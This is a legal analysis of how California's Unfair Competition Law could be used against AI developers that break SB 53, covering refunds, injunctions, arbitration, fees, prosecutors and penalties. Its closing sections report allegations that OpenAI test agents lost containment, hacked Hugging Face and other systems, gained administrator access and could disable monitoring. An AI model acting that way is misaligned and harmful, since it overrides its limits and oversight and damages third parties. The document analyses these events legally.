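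A survey about AI safety would have to improve on the one in the tobacco case by including features that customers care about more than safety, such as speed and accuracy, and by asking people to make realistic choices. It would also have to consider sellers, since a market price depends on supply as well as on what buyers will pay. In a case over hand sanitizer, the Ninth Circuit (2023) upheld the rejection of a damages model for ignoring supply.

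The best evidence would probably come from business contracts. If a developer charged banks 10% more for a version with guaranteed safety testing, that would directly show what the testing was worth to the banks. It would also help to show that a developer had to cut its prices after a newspaper exposed a violation.

Courts disagree about whether a benefit the customer gets after buying should reduce restitution. The Ninth Circuit held in *Pulaski & Middleman v. Google* (2015) that restitution is what customers paid minus what they would have paid had they known the truth, regardless of any benefit they got later. *The UCL-Now a Money Back Guarantee?* contrasts that ruling with *Tobacco Cases II*, which came a week later and took account of the value that smokers received after buying. The Ninth Circuit's rule is better for a subscriber who overpaid for a chatbot but then used it to write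 a successful novel. Under either rule, the subscriber needs evidence of a price difference.

Subscribers could seek a full refund by arguing that the developer had no right to release the model without a transparency report, but a court would probably refuse if they had used the model for months. A California appellate court denied refunds to boat insurance customers because they had received the coverage they paid for, according to GRSM's *M & F Fishing, Inc. v. Sea-Pac Insurance Managers, Inc.* A full refund would be more plausible if customers paid for a year and the developer had to withdraw the model the next day because it was so dangerous.

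### A hypothetical: the $20 subscription

Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month for six months, or $120, while the developer ignores its framework, and an expert persuades the judge that the violation lowered the value of the service by 10%. The subscriber's restitution would be $12. A million subscribers in the same position would recover $12 million.

Suppose also that one of the developer's agents broke into another company's network, and that the company paid its own engineers and consultants $400,000 to respond. The company may well have standing, but the developer never received that money, so a court can't order the developer to give it back.

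| Plaintiff | Money spent | Restitution |
|---|---|---|
| One subscriber, with proof of a 10% reduction in value | $120 | $12 |
| One million subscribers, with the same proof | $120 million | $12 million |
| One million subscribers, without proof of the reduction | $120 million | $0 |
| Company that responded to the intrusion | $400,000 | $0 |
| User of the free version | $0 | $0 |

The $12 million depends on the expert's 10% estimate. If the judge rejects that estimate, as the judge in the tobacco case did, the refund is zero even though the developer broke the law. The judge can't choose 5% instead without evidence to support it. The refund would also fall to $6 per subscriber if the violation began after three months, because only $60 of each subscriber's payments would count.

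Users of a free version have no fee to recover. If that version carries ads, the ad revenue came from advertisers, so users have no better claim to it than Korea Supply had to Lockheed's profits. A free user might argue that the developer took valuable personal data instead of money. The user would have to show that the data was their property and that the developer acquired it through the SB 53 violation, which seems unlikely if the violation was something like skipping a bioweapons test.

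### Why subscribers would need a class action

A $12 claim is too small to justify hiring a lawyer, so subscribers would need a class action. One rule that would help them is section 17203, which covers money that a defendant "may have" acquired through an unlawful practice. California courts have read those words to let unnamed class members recover without each proving that they relied on a false statement.

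But the class still needs a way to calculate everyone's refund. The developer would argue that chatbot subscribers are like Vioxx patients, because some care a great deal about safety testing and others only want help with homework. The subscribers would answer that the market price is the same for everybody. If news of the violation would have forced the developer to cut its price from $20 to $18 a month, every subscriber overpaid by $2 a month, including those who had never heard of SB 53. This is a good argument if the subscribers can prove that the price would have fallen to $18.

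Differences in the amounts owed are a smaller problem. The developer's billing records would show who paid for which months, and in the Ninth Circuit the need to calculate each person's amount doesn't by itself defeat a class action.

### The extra obstacle in federal court

Restitution and injunctions are equitable remedies, which federal courts traditionally grant only when a legal remedy, usually damages, would be inadequate. Federal courts apply that rule to UCL claims even though California doesn't.

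The leading case on restitution in federal court is the Ninth Circuit's *Sonner v. Premier Nutrition Corp.* (2020), in which Kathleen Sonner sought $32 million for a class of consumers. Shortly before trial, she dropped her claim for damages and kept the one for restitution, apparently so that a judge would decide the case instead of a jury. The Ninth Circuit held that she could not get restitution in federal court because she had not shown that damages would be inadequate.

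In *Guzman v. Polaris* (2022), the court applied the same rule to a plaintiff who had missed the deadline for claiming damages. It also held that such a dismissal must leave the plaintiff free to sue in state court.

A subscriber who relied on a false safety statement could lose a restitution claim under *Sonner*, because the developer can point to possible damages claims for fraud or under the Consumers Legal Remedies Act. A claim that the developer secretly departed from its framework has a better chance, because SB 53 provides no damages for that and, unless the framework is part of the customer's contract, other laws may not either. Federal trial judges disagreed about whether to apply *Sonner* at the start of a case or later, according to Inside Class Actions' *A Closer Look Equitable Jurisdiction in the Ninth Circuit After Sonner* (2023).

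#### Can a plaintiff stay in state court?

A plaintiff could try to avoid this problem by filing in state court, but a defendant can often move a large class action to federal court. The case generally needs more than 100 class members, more than $5 million at stake, and at least one class member from a different state than the defendant. The hypothetical $12 million case easily meets the first two conditions. Since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based in California, a plaintiff suing one of them could probably keep the case in state court by limiting the class to California citizens.

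If the case reaches federal court, the plaintiff may be able to use *Sonner* to get it sent back to state court. Jose Ruiz tried this after he bought a snow globe online for $40.49 and found eleven more charges, totaling $223.67, for collectibles he said he had not agreed to buy. He sued in state court for restitution alone. When the seller moved the case to federal court, Ruiz argued that the federal judge had to send it back because he could have claimed damages.

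Under the Ninth Circuit's *Ruiz v. The Bradford Exchange, Ltd* (2025), a federal judge can send a restitution claim like this back to state court, but the defendant can keep it in federal court by giving up the objection that damages would be adequate. A developer that keeps the objection will probably end up back in state court.

The US Supreme Court declined to review *Ruiz* in April 2026. Later that year, the Ninth Circuit applied it in *Youssef v. Great American Life Insurance Company* (2026), a class action with only a UCL claim, as many SB 53 cases would be. The trial judge had sent the case back to state court without giving the insurer a chance to drop its objection, and the Ninth Circuit reversed. It is less clear what happens to a defendant that never offers to drop the objection. In a separate opinion in March 2026, a Ninth Circuit judge would have let the trial court decide whether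 such a defendant had lost the chance to do so.

### No punitive damages and no jury

A developer that deliberately ignored its framework would owe its customers no more under the UCL than one that misread it. In *Clark v. Superior Court* (2010), the California Supreme Court confirmed that private UCL plaintiffs can't recover punitive damages or other enhanced awards. The court held that a statute letting courts triple some awards to older and disabled people doesn't apply to UCL restitution, because restitution is meant to return what the defendant took, not to punish, according to At the Lectern's *UCL Practitioner analyzes California Supreme Court’s approach to restitution* (2010).

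UCL cases in state court also carry no right to a jury, as the California Supreme Court held in *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020). The Washington Legal Foundation (2020) pointed out that this contrasts sharply with the federal courts' protection of jury trials in *Sonner*. A judge may be better than a jury at reading a technical safety framework, but a developer that doesn't fear an angry jury has less reason to settle.

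Plaintiffs who want that pressure need another claim alongside the UCL claim. The Consumers Legal Remedies Act allows actual and punitive damages, but only consumers can sue under it. The company that spent $400,000 responding to an intrusion would instead have to rely on a claim such as negligence to recover that money.

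## What could a court order a developer to do?

A court could order a developer to publish a document that SB 53 requires, and probably to run a test it promised in its framework. The court might also keep a new model off the market until the developer runs the test. But SB 53 gives a court almost no basis for stopping AI development altogether.

### An injunction without a refund

Section 17203 of the UCL lets a court issue an injunction against anyone who "engages, has engaged, or proposes to engage" in an unlawful practice. A plaintiff who has already lost money can therefore ask a court to prevent a violation the developer is only planning.

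A plaintiff can seek an injunction without being owed any restitution, as *Kwikset* confirmed. In *Clayworth v. Pfizer* (2010), pharmacies accused drug makers of fixing prices. The drug makers replied that the pharmacies had passed the higher prices on to their customers and so had lost nothing. The California Supreme Court held that the pharmacies had standing because they lost money when they paid the inflated prices, whatever happened afterwards. It didn't decide whether they could get restitution, because they could seek an injunction either way. The court called the two "wholly independent remedies" and described the injunction as the UCL's primary one.

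A company that spent $400,000 responding to an AI agent's intrusion can't recover that money under the UCL, but it can ask a judge to order the developer to follow the security commitments it broke.

Courts generally also want evidence that the violation is continuing or likely to happen again. A transparency report that is still missing is a continuing violation. If the developer published the report two weeks late, the plaintiff would need a reason to expect the next one to be late too, such as a pattern of late reports.

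### Five possible orders

The closer an order is to the text of SB 53, the easier it is to get.

#### Publish a missing document

An order to publish or complete a document that SB 53 requires is the easiest to justify, because the statute already imposes that duty. The plaintiff would have to prove that SB 53 covers the developer and the model, and that the document is missing or incomplete. The judge could set a deadline and list the required contents, but could not dictate what the developer concludes about its model's risks. The developer could still make the redactions that SB 53 permits.

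#### Correct a false statement

A court could order a developer to stop making a statement about catastrophic risk if the plaintiff proves that it is materially false or misleading and the good-faith exception doesn't apply.

An order to publish a correction goes slightly further, since SB 53 doesn't require corrections. The plaintiff would argue that a false claim on a website keeps misleading people until the company corrects it, so a correction is "necessary to prevent" the practice under section 17203.

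The developer would probably object that an order restricting its future speech violates the First Amendment. In *Balboa Island Village Inn v. Lemen* (2007), the California Supreme Court held that a court may order a defendant not to repeat statements found defamatory at trial. A plaintiff is therefore much more likely to get such an order after a trial than at the start of a case. The order should also allow for changes in the facts, because a false claim that outside experts tested a model could become true if they test it later.

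#### Carry out a promised assessment

A large developer must comply with its framework, so a court could order it to run a test that the framework promises. The plaintiff would have to prove that the promise was firm, that it applied to the model, and that the developer didn't run the test. The dispute over whether OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex shows how hard the first two can be to prove.

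The developer's framework also limits what a court can order. If the developer promises to test each model with a particular set of hacking challenges, a judge can order it to run those tests. If it promises only to "evaluate cyber risk", the judge can order an evaluation but would have trouble justifying a particular method.

An appeal could delay a court-ordered test for a long time. The California Supreme Court explained in *Daly v. San Bernardino County Board of Supervisors* (2021) that an appeal automatically suspends an injunction that requires the defendant to act, but usually not one that only preserves the existing situation. The same rule would delay an order to publish a document.

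#### Withhold a model until the test is done

An order that keeps an unreleased model off the market would normally stay in force during an appeal, because it preserves the existing situation. An order to withdraw a model that people already use would probably be on hold until the appeal ends.

A court could forbid a developer to deploy a new model without a transparency report, because SB 53 requires one before or at the time of deployment. The developer could comply in a day if the report was ready, and SB 53 doesn't require it to get permission to release the model.

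A court could block a model's release over a skipped test if the developer promised in its framework to finish the test before release, because releasing the model early would then break the law. If the developer promised the test but gave no deadline, the plaintiff would have to show that the developer won't run it unless the court blocks the release.

Timing is the main practical problem. Outsiders seldom know before a release that a developer has skipped a test, and a full trial would come too late to stop the release. The plaintiff would need a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that a judge grants after weighing the plaintiff's likelihood of winning and the harm to each side. California law requires private plaintiffs to post a bond to cover the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. If a model would earn $5 million a day and the order delayed it by 20 days, the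 developer could ask for a $100 million bond, which few nonprofits or subscribers could afford.

#### Stop developing AI

SB 53 doesn't support an order to halt AI development generally. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, it requires neither a "kill switch" nor a rigid testing regime. The nonprofits that want a San Francisco judge to freeze the development of more capable AI therefore need another legal basis, such as public nuisance.

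The exception would be a developer that promises in its framework to pause, for example by committing to stop training any model that can reliably evade its monitoring. A court could order the developer to keep that promise for a particular model if the plaintiff proved that the model had reached the threshold. This would be very hard to prove, because the developer has the test results and usually reserves the right to judge what they mean.

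### What if the developer changes its framework?

A developer can delete a promised test from its framework without anyone's approval, as long as it publishes the change and a justification. The duty to "comply with" the framework then no longer includes the test, and a judge would have little basis for ordering it. A developer already ordered to run the test could ask the judge to cancel the injunction, because California law allows courts to modify injunctions when the facts or the law change.

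Any suit over a framework has a serious weakness. The plaintiff could spend two years proving that the developer skipped a test and then get no order because the developer dropped that test from its framework the week before trial.

A developer that amends its framework to drop a safety measure during a lawsuit over that measure must still explain the change publicly, and the amendment doesn't affect claims for refunds over the earlier period. If the developer doesn't publish a justification, a court could order it to publish one.

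A developer that stops breaking the law without changing its framework may still face an injunction. In *McGill v. Citibank, N.A.* (2017), the California Supreme Court quoted an earlier decision's statement that stopping voluntarily is a factor for the judge to consider but "is not determinative". A developer that ran a skipped test only after being sued might skip it again for the next model.

A plaintiff might try to get around amendments by asking for an order to "comply with SB 53" or with whatever framework is in force. Judges tend to dislike such orders because a company can't easily tell what would put it in contempt. An order naming specific steps is easier to enforce, but an amendment can more easily make it obsolete.

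### When a court may decline to get involved

Injunctions and restitution under the UCL are discretionary, so a judge can refuse to decide a case that would be better handled elsewhere. This is called judicial abstention, and it can end the case. The primary jurisdiction doctrine, which delayed the insurance claim in *Farmers*, only makes the plaintiff wait for an agency.

Courts usually abstain for one of three reasons: the case would have them do an agency's job, it would have them set complex economic policy, or the injunction would be too burdensome to supervise when a better remedy exists.

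#### The health care cases

In *Desert Healthcare District v. PacifiCare* (2001), a health plan paid a doctors' group a flat fee per patient, and the group was supposed to pay for hospital care. The group went bankrupt, leaving a hospital with millions of dollars in unpaid bills. The hospital sued the health plan under the UCL for shifting too much financial risk to the group. The Court of Appeal refused to intervene because a judge would have had to decide how much risk was appropriate, which would have pulled the court "deep into the thicket of the health care finance industry".

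Justice Kitching (2007), in *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital*, extended the idea to a numerical rule. California required nursing homes to provide at least 3.2 hours of nursing per patient per day, and a resident alleged that a company with more than 20 facilities fell short. A judge would have had to work out which rule applied to each facility, classify its employees and count their hours, and then perhaps supervise injunctions across the state. A state department already had the staff and legal power to do this.

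In *Hambrick v. Healthcare Partners Medical Group* (2015), a patient argued that a medical group had taken on so much of the financial risk of hospital care that it needed a health plan license. Neither the Legislature nor the regulator had said how much risk required a license. The California Court of Appeal left that question to the regulator.

A developer would cite all three cases and argue that AI safety is at least as technical as hospital finance. *Alvarado* is the most worrying for a plaintiff, because the court abstained even though the Legislature had set a clear minimum.

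#### Why a promise is easier to enforce

A plaintiff would answer that the developer has already decided how safe its AI model should be and put that in writing, so the judge doesn't have to decide. Courts routinely read documents and check whether companies followed them. In *Arce v. Kaiser Foundation Health Plan* (2010), which *Hambrick* discusses at length, parents challenged a health plan's blanket refusal to cover certain autism therapies. The Court of Appeal let the case proceed because the judge only had to interpret a statute and the plan's own contract.

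The closest precedent for SB 53 is probably *People v. Kaiser Foundation Health Plan* (2024), because it concerned a duty to publish accurate information. The San Diego City Attorney sued Kaiser over errors in its directories of doctors, and the trial judge abstained. According to Horvitz & Levy's *A trial court may not abstain from adjudicating Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the Court of Appeal reversed because the Legislature had already made the policy decisions and the judge only had to enforce them. An order against Kaiser also wouldn't have required continuous monitoring.

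Abstention also generally requires another way to resolve the dispute. In *Klein v. Chevron* (2012), drivers complained that they got less energy per gallon when gasoline was warm. A state agency had studied the problem but could not offer them a remedy, so the court refused to abstain. SB 53 similarly gives users no agency that could order a developer to run a test. The developer could point to the Attorney General, but the penalties he can seek under SB 53 wouldn't require it to run the test either.

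The plaintiff's answer is much weaker when the promise is vague. If a developer promises in its framework not to release a model with "unacceptable" risk, the judge would have to decide what risk is acceptable, as in *Desert Healthcare*. The judge would also have to keep supervising an order to monitor AI agents continuously, but could reduce that burden by requiring regular reports from an independent expert.

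Abstention is hard to predict because appellate courts usually defer to the trial judge's choice. Five years after *Alvarado*, the California Court of Appeal revived a similar suit over nursing home staffing in *Shuts v. Covenant Holdco* (2012). A judge would be unlikely to abstain if asked to order a developer to publish a missing report, but might well refuse to decide whether a model was too dangerous to release.

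### Arbitration clauses

Many companies require customers to take disputes individually to a private arbitrator instead of suing. OpenAI's consumer terms did this in early 2025 for most disputes with American users, although a new user could opt out within 30 days. Anthropic's and Google's consumer terms at that time sent disputes to courts in California. Companies revise these terms often, so a plaintiff should check the version they accepted.

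A company attacked by an AI agent usually hasn't agreed to the developer's terms. A nonprofit probably hasn't either, unless it tests the developer's models through its own account.

#### *McGill v. Citibank*

Sharon McGill paid Citibank for a plan that was supposed to cover some of her credit card bills if she lost her job. She lost it in 2008, and later sued over how the bank marketed the plan and handled her claim. Citibank's terms sent every dispute to arbitration and barred the arbitrator from ordering anything that would benefit other people. Together, these terms prevented McGill from getting a public injunction either in court or in arbitration.

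The California Supreme Court unanimously refused to enforce that restriction. A public injunction is one whose main purpose is to protect the general public from future violations. Under California's Civil Code, a private contract can't override "a law established for a public reason". The Federal Arbitration Act generally requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements, but Justice Chin reasoned that it also lets them apply contract rules that aren't specific to arbitration, such as this one.

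The court also held that a plaintiff who has lost money can seek a public injunction without bringing a class action. One subscriber could therefore ask a judge to order a developer to follow its framework for everybody's benefit.

*McGill* doesn't protect claims for refunds. Under the US Supreme Court's decision in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), companies can generally use arbitration clauses to prevent class actions. A million subscribers who had each overpaid by $12 might have to go to arbitration separately, and hardly any would bother. The judge might also pause the request for an injunction until a subscriber's own arbitration was over.

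#### What makes an injunction public?

Later courts narrowed *McGill*. In two employment cases, California appellate courts held that the injunctions were private because they would help only the plaintiff or the company's other employees. The Ninth Circuit went further in *Hodges v. Comcast* (2021), where a former subscriber wanted Comcast to explain more clearly what personal data it collected. A majority held that this would benefit only Comcast's subscribers, not the general public.

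California courts have been more generous to customers. In *Khan v. Coinbase, Inc.* (2025), the California Court of Appeal considered a claim that a cryptocurrency company hid a fee of about 1% in its quoted prices. Coinbase argued that only account holders saw those prices. The court answered that anybody can open an account, and compared doing so to walking into a shop. It thought the injunction would count as public even under the *Hodges* test. The California Supreme Court's July 2026 list of pending civil cases doesn't include *Khan*, so the decision appears safe for now.

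An earlier case against the same company, *Kramer v. Coinbase* (2024), more closely resembles a suit over a false safety statement. Customers whose accounts had been hacked accused Coinbase of exaggerating its security and asked for an order against misleading marketing. The Court of Appeal treated this as a request for a public injunction. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Coinbase's appeal in October 2025. The ABA Banking Journal's *U.S. Supreme Court declines to clarify FAA preemption of California’s McGill rule* (2025), from a bankers' group that had supported Coinbase, says the refusal leaves state and federal courts in conflict over how far *McGill* extends.

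An order to follow a safety framework should count as public under either approach. A catastrophe caused by an AI model could kill people who had never used it, so the order would protect far more people than just the developer's subscribers. The argument is weaker if the plaintiff only asks for something that helps existing customers, such as an email explaining which tests the developer skipped.

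A developer can also avoid *McGill* by writing an arbitration clause that lets the arbitrator issue public injunctions. The Ninth Circuit enforced a clause like that in *DiCarlo v. MoneyLion* (2021) because the customer could still get the injunction in arbitration. In an SB 53 case, such a clause would leave a private arbitrator to decide whether the developer had to follow its framework, probably without a public hearing.

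### Standing for an injunction in federal court

In federal court, a plaintiff who wants an injunction must show that they face a real threat of future harm and that damages would be inadequate. A deceived customer may have trouble showing the threat, because they now know the truth and can't be fooled the same way again.

The Ninth Circuit eased this problem in *Davidson v. Kimberly-Clark* (2018). Jennifer Davidson had paid extra for wipes labeled "flushable" and alleged they weren't. She still wanted to buy flushable wipes, but couldn't tell from the packet whether the company had improved them. The court held that her inability to trust the label was a sufficient threat of harm.

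A subscriber could make the same argument about a framework. They might want to resubscribe if the developer ran the promised tests, but have no way to find out whether it did. The argument is weaker for a missing transparency report, because the subscriber can check the developer's website for one. Some federal trial judges have denied standing to shoppers who could have checked a claim by reading the rest of the label.

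A company attacked by an AI agent would have to show that another attack is likely. This would be easier if the developer were still running similar agents with the same security gaps.

If the developer has moved the case from state to federal court and the plaintiff fails this test, the federal judge generally has to send the claim back instead of dismissing it. The claim could then continue in state court, because Section 17204 requires a past loss of money or property but not a separate threat to the plaintiff.

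### Who pays the lawyers?

An injunction doesn't produce any money from which to pay the plaintiff's lawyer. The UCL doesn't provide for attorney's fees, but section 1021.5 of California's Code of Civil Procedure lets a court order the losing side to pay them when a case enforces an important right affecting the public interest. The case must also bring a significant benefit to the public or a large group of people, and the cost of private enforcement must make an award appropriate.

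In *Conservatorship of Whitley* (2010), the California Supreme Court explained that the judge should compare the plaintiff's expected financial gain with the cost of the case. A subscriber with $12 at stake in a case that takes $500,000 of legal work qualifies on that point. A competitor that hopes to win a $50 million contract probably doesn't, because the contract gave it enough reason to pay its own legal costs.

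The benefit to the public depends on what the plaintiff achieves. Forcing a developer to disclose the results of a bioweapons test would be a strong basis for fees, while getting it to add a missing list of supported languages probably wouldn't be.

A plaintiff can sometimes collect attorney's fees without winning a judgment. In *Graham v. DaimlerChrysler* (2004), the company had overstated how much weight one of its trucks could tow, and it offered to buy the trucks back soon after a customer sued. The California Supreme Court held that a plaintiff can recover fees if the lawsuit had merit, it caused the defendant to change its behavior, and the plaintiff first made a reasonable attempt to settle.

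This rule suits SB 53 well. A developer sued over a missing transparency report will probably publish it quickly and ask the judge to dismiss the case. If the plaintiff had written to the developer before suing, without success, the developer might still have to pay the plaintiff's lawyers. But if a developer is sued over a promise in its framework and responds by deleting the promise, the plaintiff hasn't obtained anything like the order they wanted and would have a hard time claiming fees.

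## Can public prosecutors use the same route?

Public prosecutors can use the UCL against SB 53 violations more easily than private plaintiffs, because they don't have to show a loss of money or property. They can also seek civil penalties. The Attorney General's power to do this is fairly secure. A district attorney or city attorney probably has it too, but a developer would object that SB 53 reserves penalties for the Attorney General.

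### Who can sue, and for what

Section 17204 of the UCL lets these officials sue in the name of the People of California:

- the Attorney General;
- the district attorney of any county;
- the city attorney of any city with more than 750,000 people, which means Los Angeles, San Diego and San Jose, and the city attorney of San Francisco, which is both a city and a county;
- the county counsel (a county's civil lawyer) of any county containing a city that large;
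- a full-time city prosecutor, with the district attorney's consent;
- any other county counsel, but only over violations of a county ordinance and by agreement with the district attorney.

A 2021 amendment added the county counsels of the largest counties to the list of officials who can sue. Section 17206, which sets the penalties, has the same list. The older list in the California Legislature's *California 2019 AB3020 Introduced* does not include these county counsels.

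Public prosecutors don't need to have suffered a loss themselves, so a district attorney could ask a judge to order a company to run a bioweapons-risk test it had skipped, even if the model had harmed no one. The Attorney General can also subpoena a company before suing it, which a private plaintiff can't do.

A local prosecutor's case can cover the whole state. In *Abbott Laboratories v. Superior Court* (2020), the California Supreme Court ruled that Orange County's district attorney could seek relief from drug companies for overpayments outside the county, because nothing in the UCL confines a district attorney to violations inside it. The same reasoning should also apply to a city attorney. San Francisco's city attorney, whose city is home to both OpenAI and Anthropic, could therefore try to sue on behalf of users in San Diego.

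### Can a local prosecutor collect penalties?

Under SB 53, only the Attorney General can recover "a civil penalty described in this section". A district attorney would argue that this limit doesn't apply to the penalty in section 17206, which the UCL describes and SB 53 doesn't mention. Section 17205 also supports this argument, because it covers the UCL's penalties as well as its remedies.

California courts have let local prosecutors bring UCL claims over violations of other regulatory laws. In *People v. McKale* (1979), a district attorney sued a mobile home park under the UCL for breaking state rules for those parks. The California Supreme Court held that a UCL action can proceed alongside a statute's own enforcement system. In *Blue Cross of California v. Superior Court* (2009), a Court of Appeal let the Los Angeles City Attorney sue a health plan over violations of a law that a state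 department enforces.

*Solus Industrial Innovations v. Superior Court* (2018) shows that a prosecutor can use the UCL to seek large penalties for violations of another law. In 2009, a water heater exploded at a plastics factory in Orange County and killed two workers. The state's workplace safety agency cited the company and proposed fines. The district attorney then sued under the UCL over alleged violations of workplace safety rules, seeking up to $2,500 per employee per day for almost 16 months, or up to about $1.2 million per employee. The California Supreme Court unanimously rejected the company's argument that federal workplace safety law preempted the claim.

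*Solus* is useful to a local prosecutor, but it decided a question of federal law. It doesn't establish that a district attorney can collect UCL penalties when a California statute lets only someone else collect the penalties it sets.

The developer's objection is stronger against a district attorney than against a private plaintiff. A district attorney who seeks a fine wants much the same thing that the Legislature told only the Attorney General to collect, whereas SB 53's penalty clause doesn't cover the injunction a subscriber would seek. The developer would say that the word "only" has very little effect if 58 district attorneys can also fine it for ignoring its framework.

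It would still have some effect, because only the Attorney General could seek up to $1 million for a single violation. The Attorney General also has some control over local cases. The California Constitution puts district attorneys under his direct supervision, and he can take over their prosecutions, though he has less authority over city attorneys. A judge setting a UCL penalty must also consider how serious the misconduct was and whether it was willful, so severity would affect the penalty in a local case, as it does under SB 53.

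The local prosecutor has the better argument on the text and perhaps a 65% chance of being allowed to seek penalties. A prosecutor who seeks only an injunction should have a higher chance of being allowed to proceed, at least as good as a private plaintiff's.

#### Fining smaller developers

UCL penalties would matter most for developers below SB 53's revenue threshold, since the act sets no penalties for them. Such a developer could cite in its defense a finding in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". This suggests legislators expected to write tougher rules for these companies later.

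But the UCL's penalties already applied to unlawful business practices when legislators passed SB 53, so the finding is a stronger reason for a judge to keep the penalty small than to refuse one.

### Does SB 53's local-law clause stop these suits?

Section 5(f) of SB 53 overrides recent local laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. A new Los Angeles ordinance requiring developers to get an outside audit before each release would have no effect.

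A lawsuit by the Los Angeles City Attorney that borrows SB 53 differs from a city rule because it enforces two state statutes, SB 53 and the Unfair Competition Law, on behalf of the People of California.

The developer could argue that the clause exists to give companies one set of rules, and that lawsuits by dozens of local officials would undermine that purpose. Two judges might read the same framework differently and order the company to do incompatible things. This is a real problem, but California courts can coordinate related cases before one judge, and an appeal can resolve a disagreement about what SB 53 means. Legislators also wrote the clause about local lawmaking and could have added local prosecutions.

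The clause does block one narrow kind of suit. A county counsel who can sue only over violations of a county ordinance can't rely on a new ordinance about catastrophic risk, because SB 53 would override it.

### How courts count violations

One maximum penalty under SB 53 equals the penalties for 400 UCL violations at $2,500 each. Under the California Legislature's *California § 17206.2* (2026), courts can add up to $2,500 per violation when the victims include service members or veterans, and a similar provision covers older and disabled people.

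The UCL doesn't define what counts as a single violation, so courts decide case by case, looking at the type of misconduct, how often it happened and how many people it affected. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), a case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, the California Supreme Court counted one violation for each person who heard the sellers' misrepresentations, however many that person heard.

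*People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022) shows how large the penalties can get. The Attorney General sued the company over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, which had caused serious complications in some women. The trial judge counted violations by the number of deceptive communications, such as brochures and the instructions packed with the products. He found 153,351 violations of the UCL and 121,844 of the state's false advertising law, and imposed a penalty of $1,250 for each, half the maximum, for a total of almost $344 million.

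The Court of Appeal reduced the penalty to about $302 million because the judge had also counted conversations between sales representatives and doctors, and the state had not proved what the representatives said in them. A prosecutor in an SB 53 case would likewise need evidence of each statement, which is much easier to get for a web page than for a sales call.

The Hugging Face attack shows how much the penalty depends on how a court counts violations. Each row below assumes that a court found a UCL violation and imposed the maximum penalty. The last row is hypothetical.

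| What the court counts | Violations | Maximum UCL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The attack as a whole | 1 | $2,500 |
| Each of the 80 losses of control that OpenAI acknowledged | 80 | $200,000 |
| Each agent that joined the attack | 700 | $1.75 million |
| Each of one million users who saw a false safety claim | 1,000,000 | $2.5 billion |

Counting each agent as a separate violation would be hard to justify, since one decision by OpenAI might have let all 700 out. A judge would also probably not impose anything close to $2.5 billion, because both the UCL's penalty factors and the constitutional ban on excessive fines require some proportion between the penalty and the misconduct.

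Judging by the table, prosecutors seem to have a financial reason to prefer suing over public statements. A skipped internal test might count as one violation, with a $2,500 penalty. That is trivial for a large developer, and SB 53's own penalty would be far more useful. But if the developer falsely claimed to have run the test, each customer who received that claim could count as a separate violation.

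Local officials may have a further incentive to sue, because the county receives all the penalties when a district attorney wins but splits them with the state when the Attorney General wins. The county must spend the penalties from a district attorney's case on enforcing consumer protection laws.

### The Attorney General's suit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta's suit against OpenAI is the first big test of the UCL in AI safety. He filed it in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. He had announced an investigation in September, according to *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Holtzclaw, 2026). The defendants are OpenAI's nonprofit and for-profit arms, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC.

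#### What Bonta alleges

The complaint begins with the July attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards from models during testing and that, by its own account, it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face reported the attack days later.

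He treats the attack as one of many incidents, citing the more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI acknowledged. Agents allegedly also attacked databases of widely used computer code and foreign government databases containing health information. They got administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

Two further allegations resemble breaches of SB 53's duties. Bonta says that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and that it misled customers and the public by promising robust monitoring and secure test environments. He also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation. He says it responded to his subpoenas with mostly public information, along with redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

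These are allegations, and OpenAI hasn't had to answer them in court yet. But the company's reported admission about the 80 incidents will be hard to explain away, even if many of them turn out to be minor.

#### What he wants

The complaint's caption lists the relief sought as abatement, an injunction, civil penalties and other equitable relief. It cites the UCL and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public officials act against a public nuisance. A public nuisance is roughly something that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or property of a considerable number of people.

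Abating a nuisance means removing it. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California Court of Appeal upheld an order making paint companies pay into a fund to clean up lead paint in older homes. For OpenAI, abatement might mean isolating its test systems from the internet or paying for outside monitoring.

Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he describes, as Boone reports. Private UCL plaintiffs can't demand disgorgement, but a 2023 California law lets courts order it in UCL cases that the Attorney General brings. Disgorgement may be hard to apply here, since experimental models that the public can't use don't directly earn anything.

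Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that the suit seeks damages, but the caption doesn't list them, and they aren't available under the UCL.

#### OpenAI's response

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the Attorney General's office.

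The first point is a weak defense, because a company can't usually excuse an unlawful practice by showing that its competitors do the same. It could still help OpenAI argue that its precautions were reasonable by industry standards, which may matter more to the nuisance claim.

OpenAI's new safeguards could help it oppose an injunction. According to Holtzclaw, the company said in August that it was creating more isolated sandboxes, restricting internet access and spending more on monitoring its models' written reasoning. Bonta will presumably cite OpenAI's October report that agents used inside the company could disable monitoring.

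### Does the complaint rely on SB 53?

It is not yet clear whether Bonta relies on SB 53, which doesn't appear in the caption or opening paragraphs of the complaint. Its absence from the caption makes a separate claim for SB 53 penalties less likely, since lawyers normally cite the statutes they sue under there. But a caption doesn't have to list every law that a UCL claim is based on, so the complaint's detailed counts could still base the UCL claim on SB 53 violations. Press reports that mention only the UCL and public nuisance don't settle the question either.

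The allegation about internal policies doesn't prove that Bonta is borrowing SB 53. SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow its published framework, but "internal policies" could mean unpublished rules for employees. Breaches of those rules could still help show that OpenAI's public promises were misleading.

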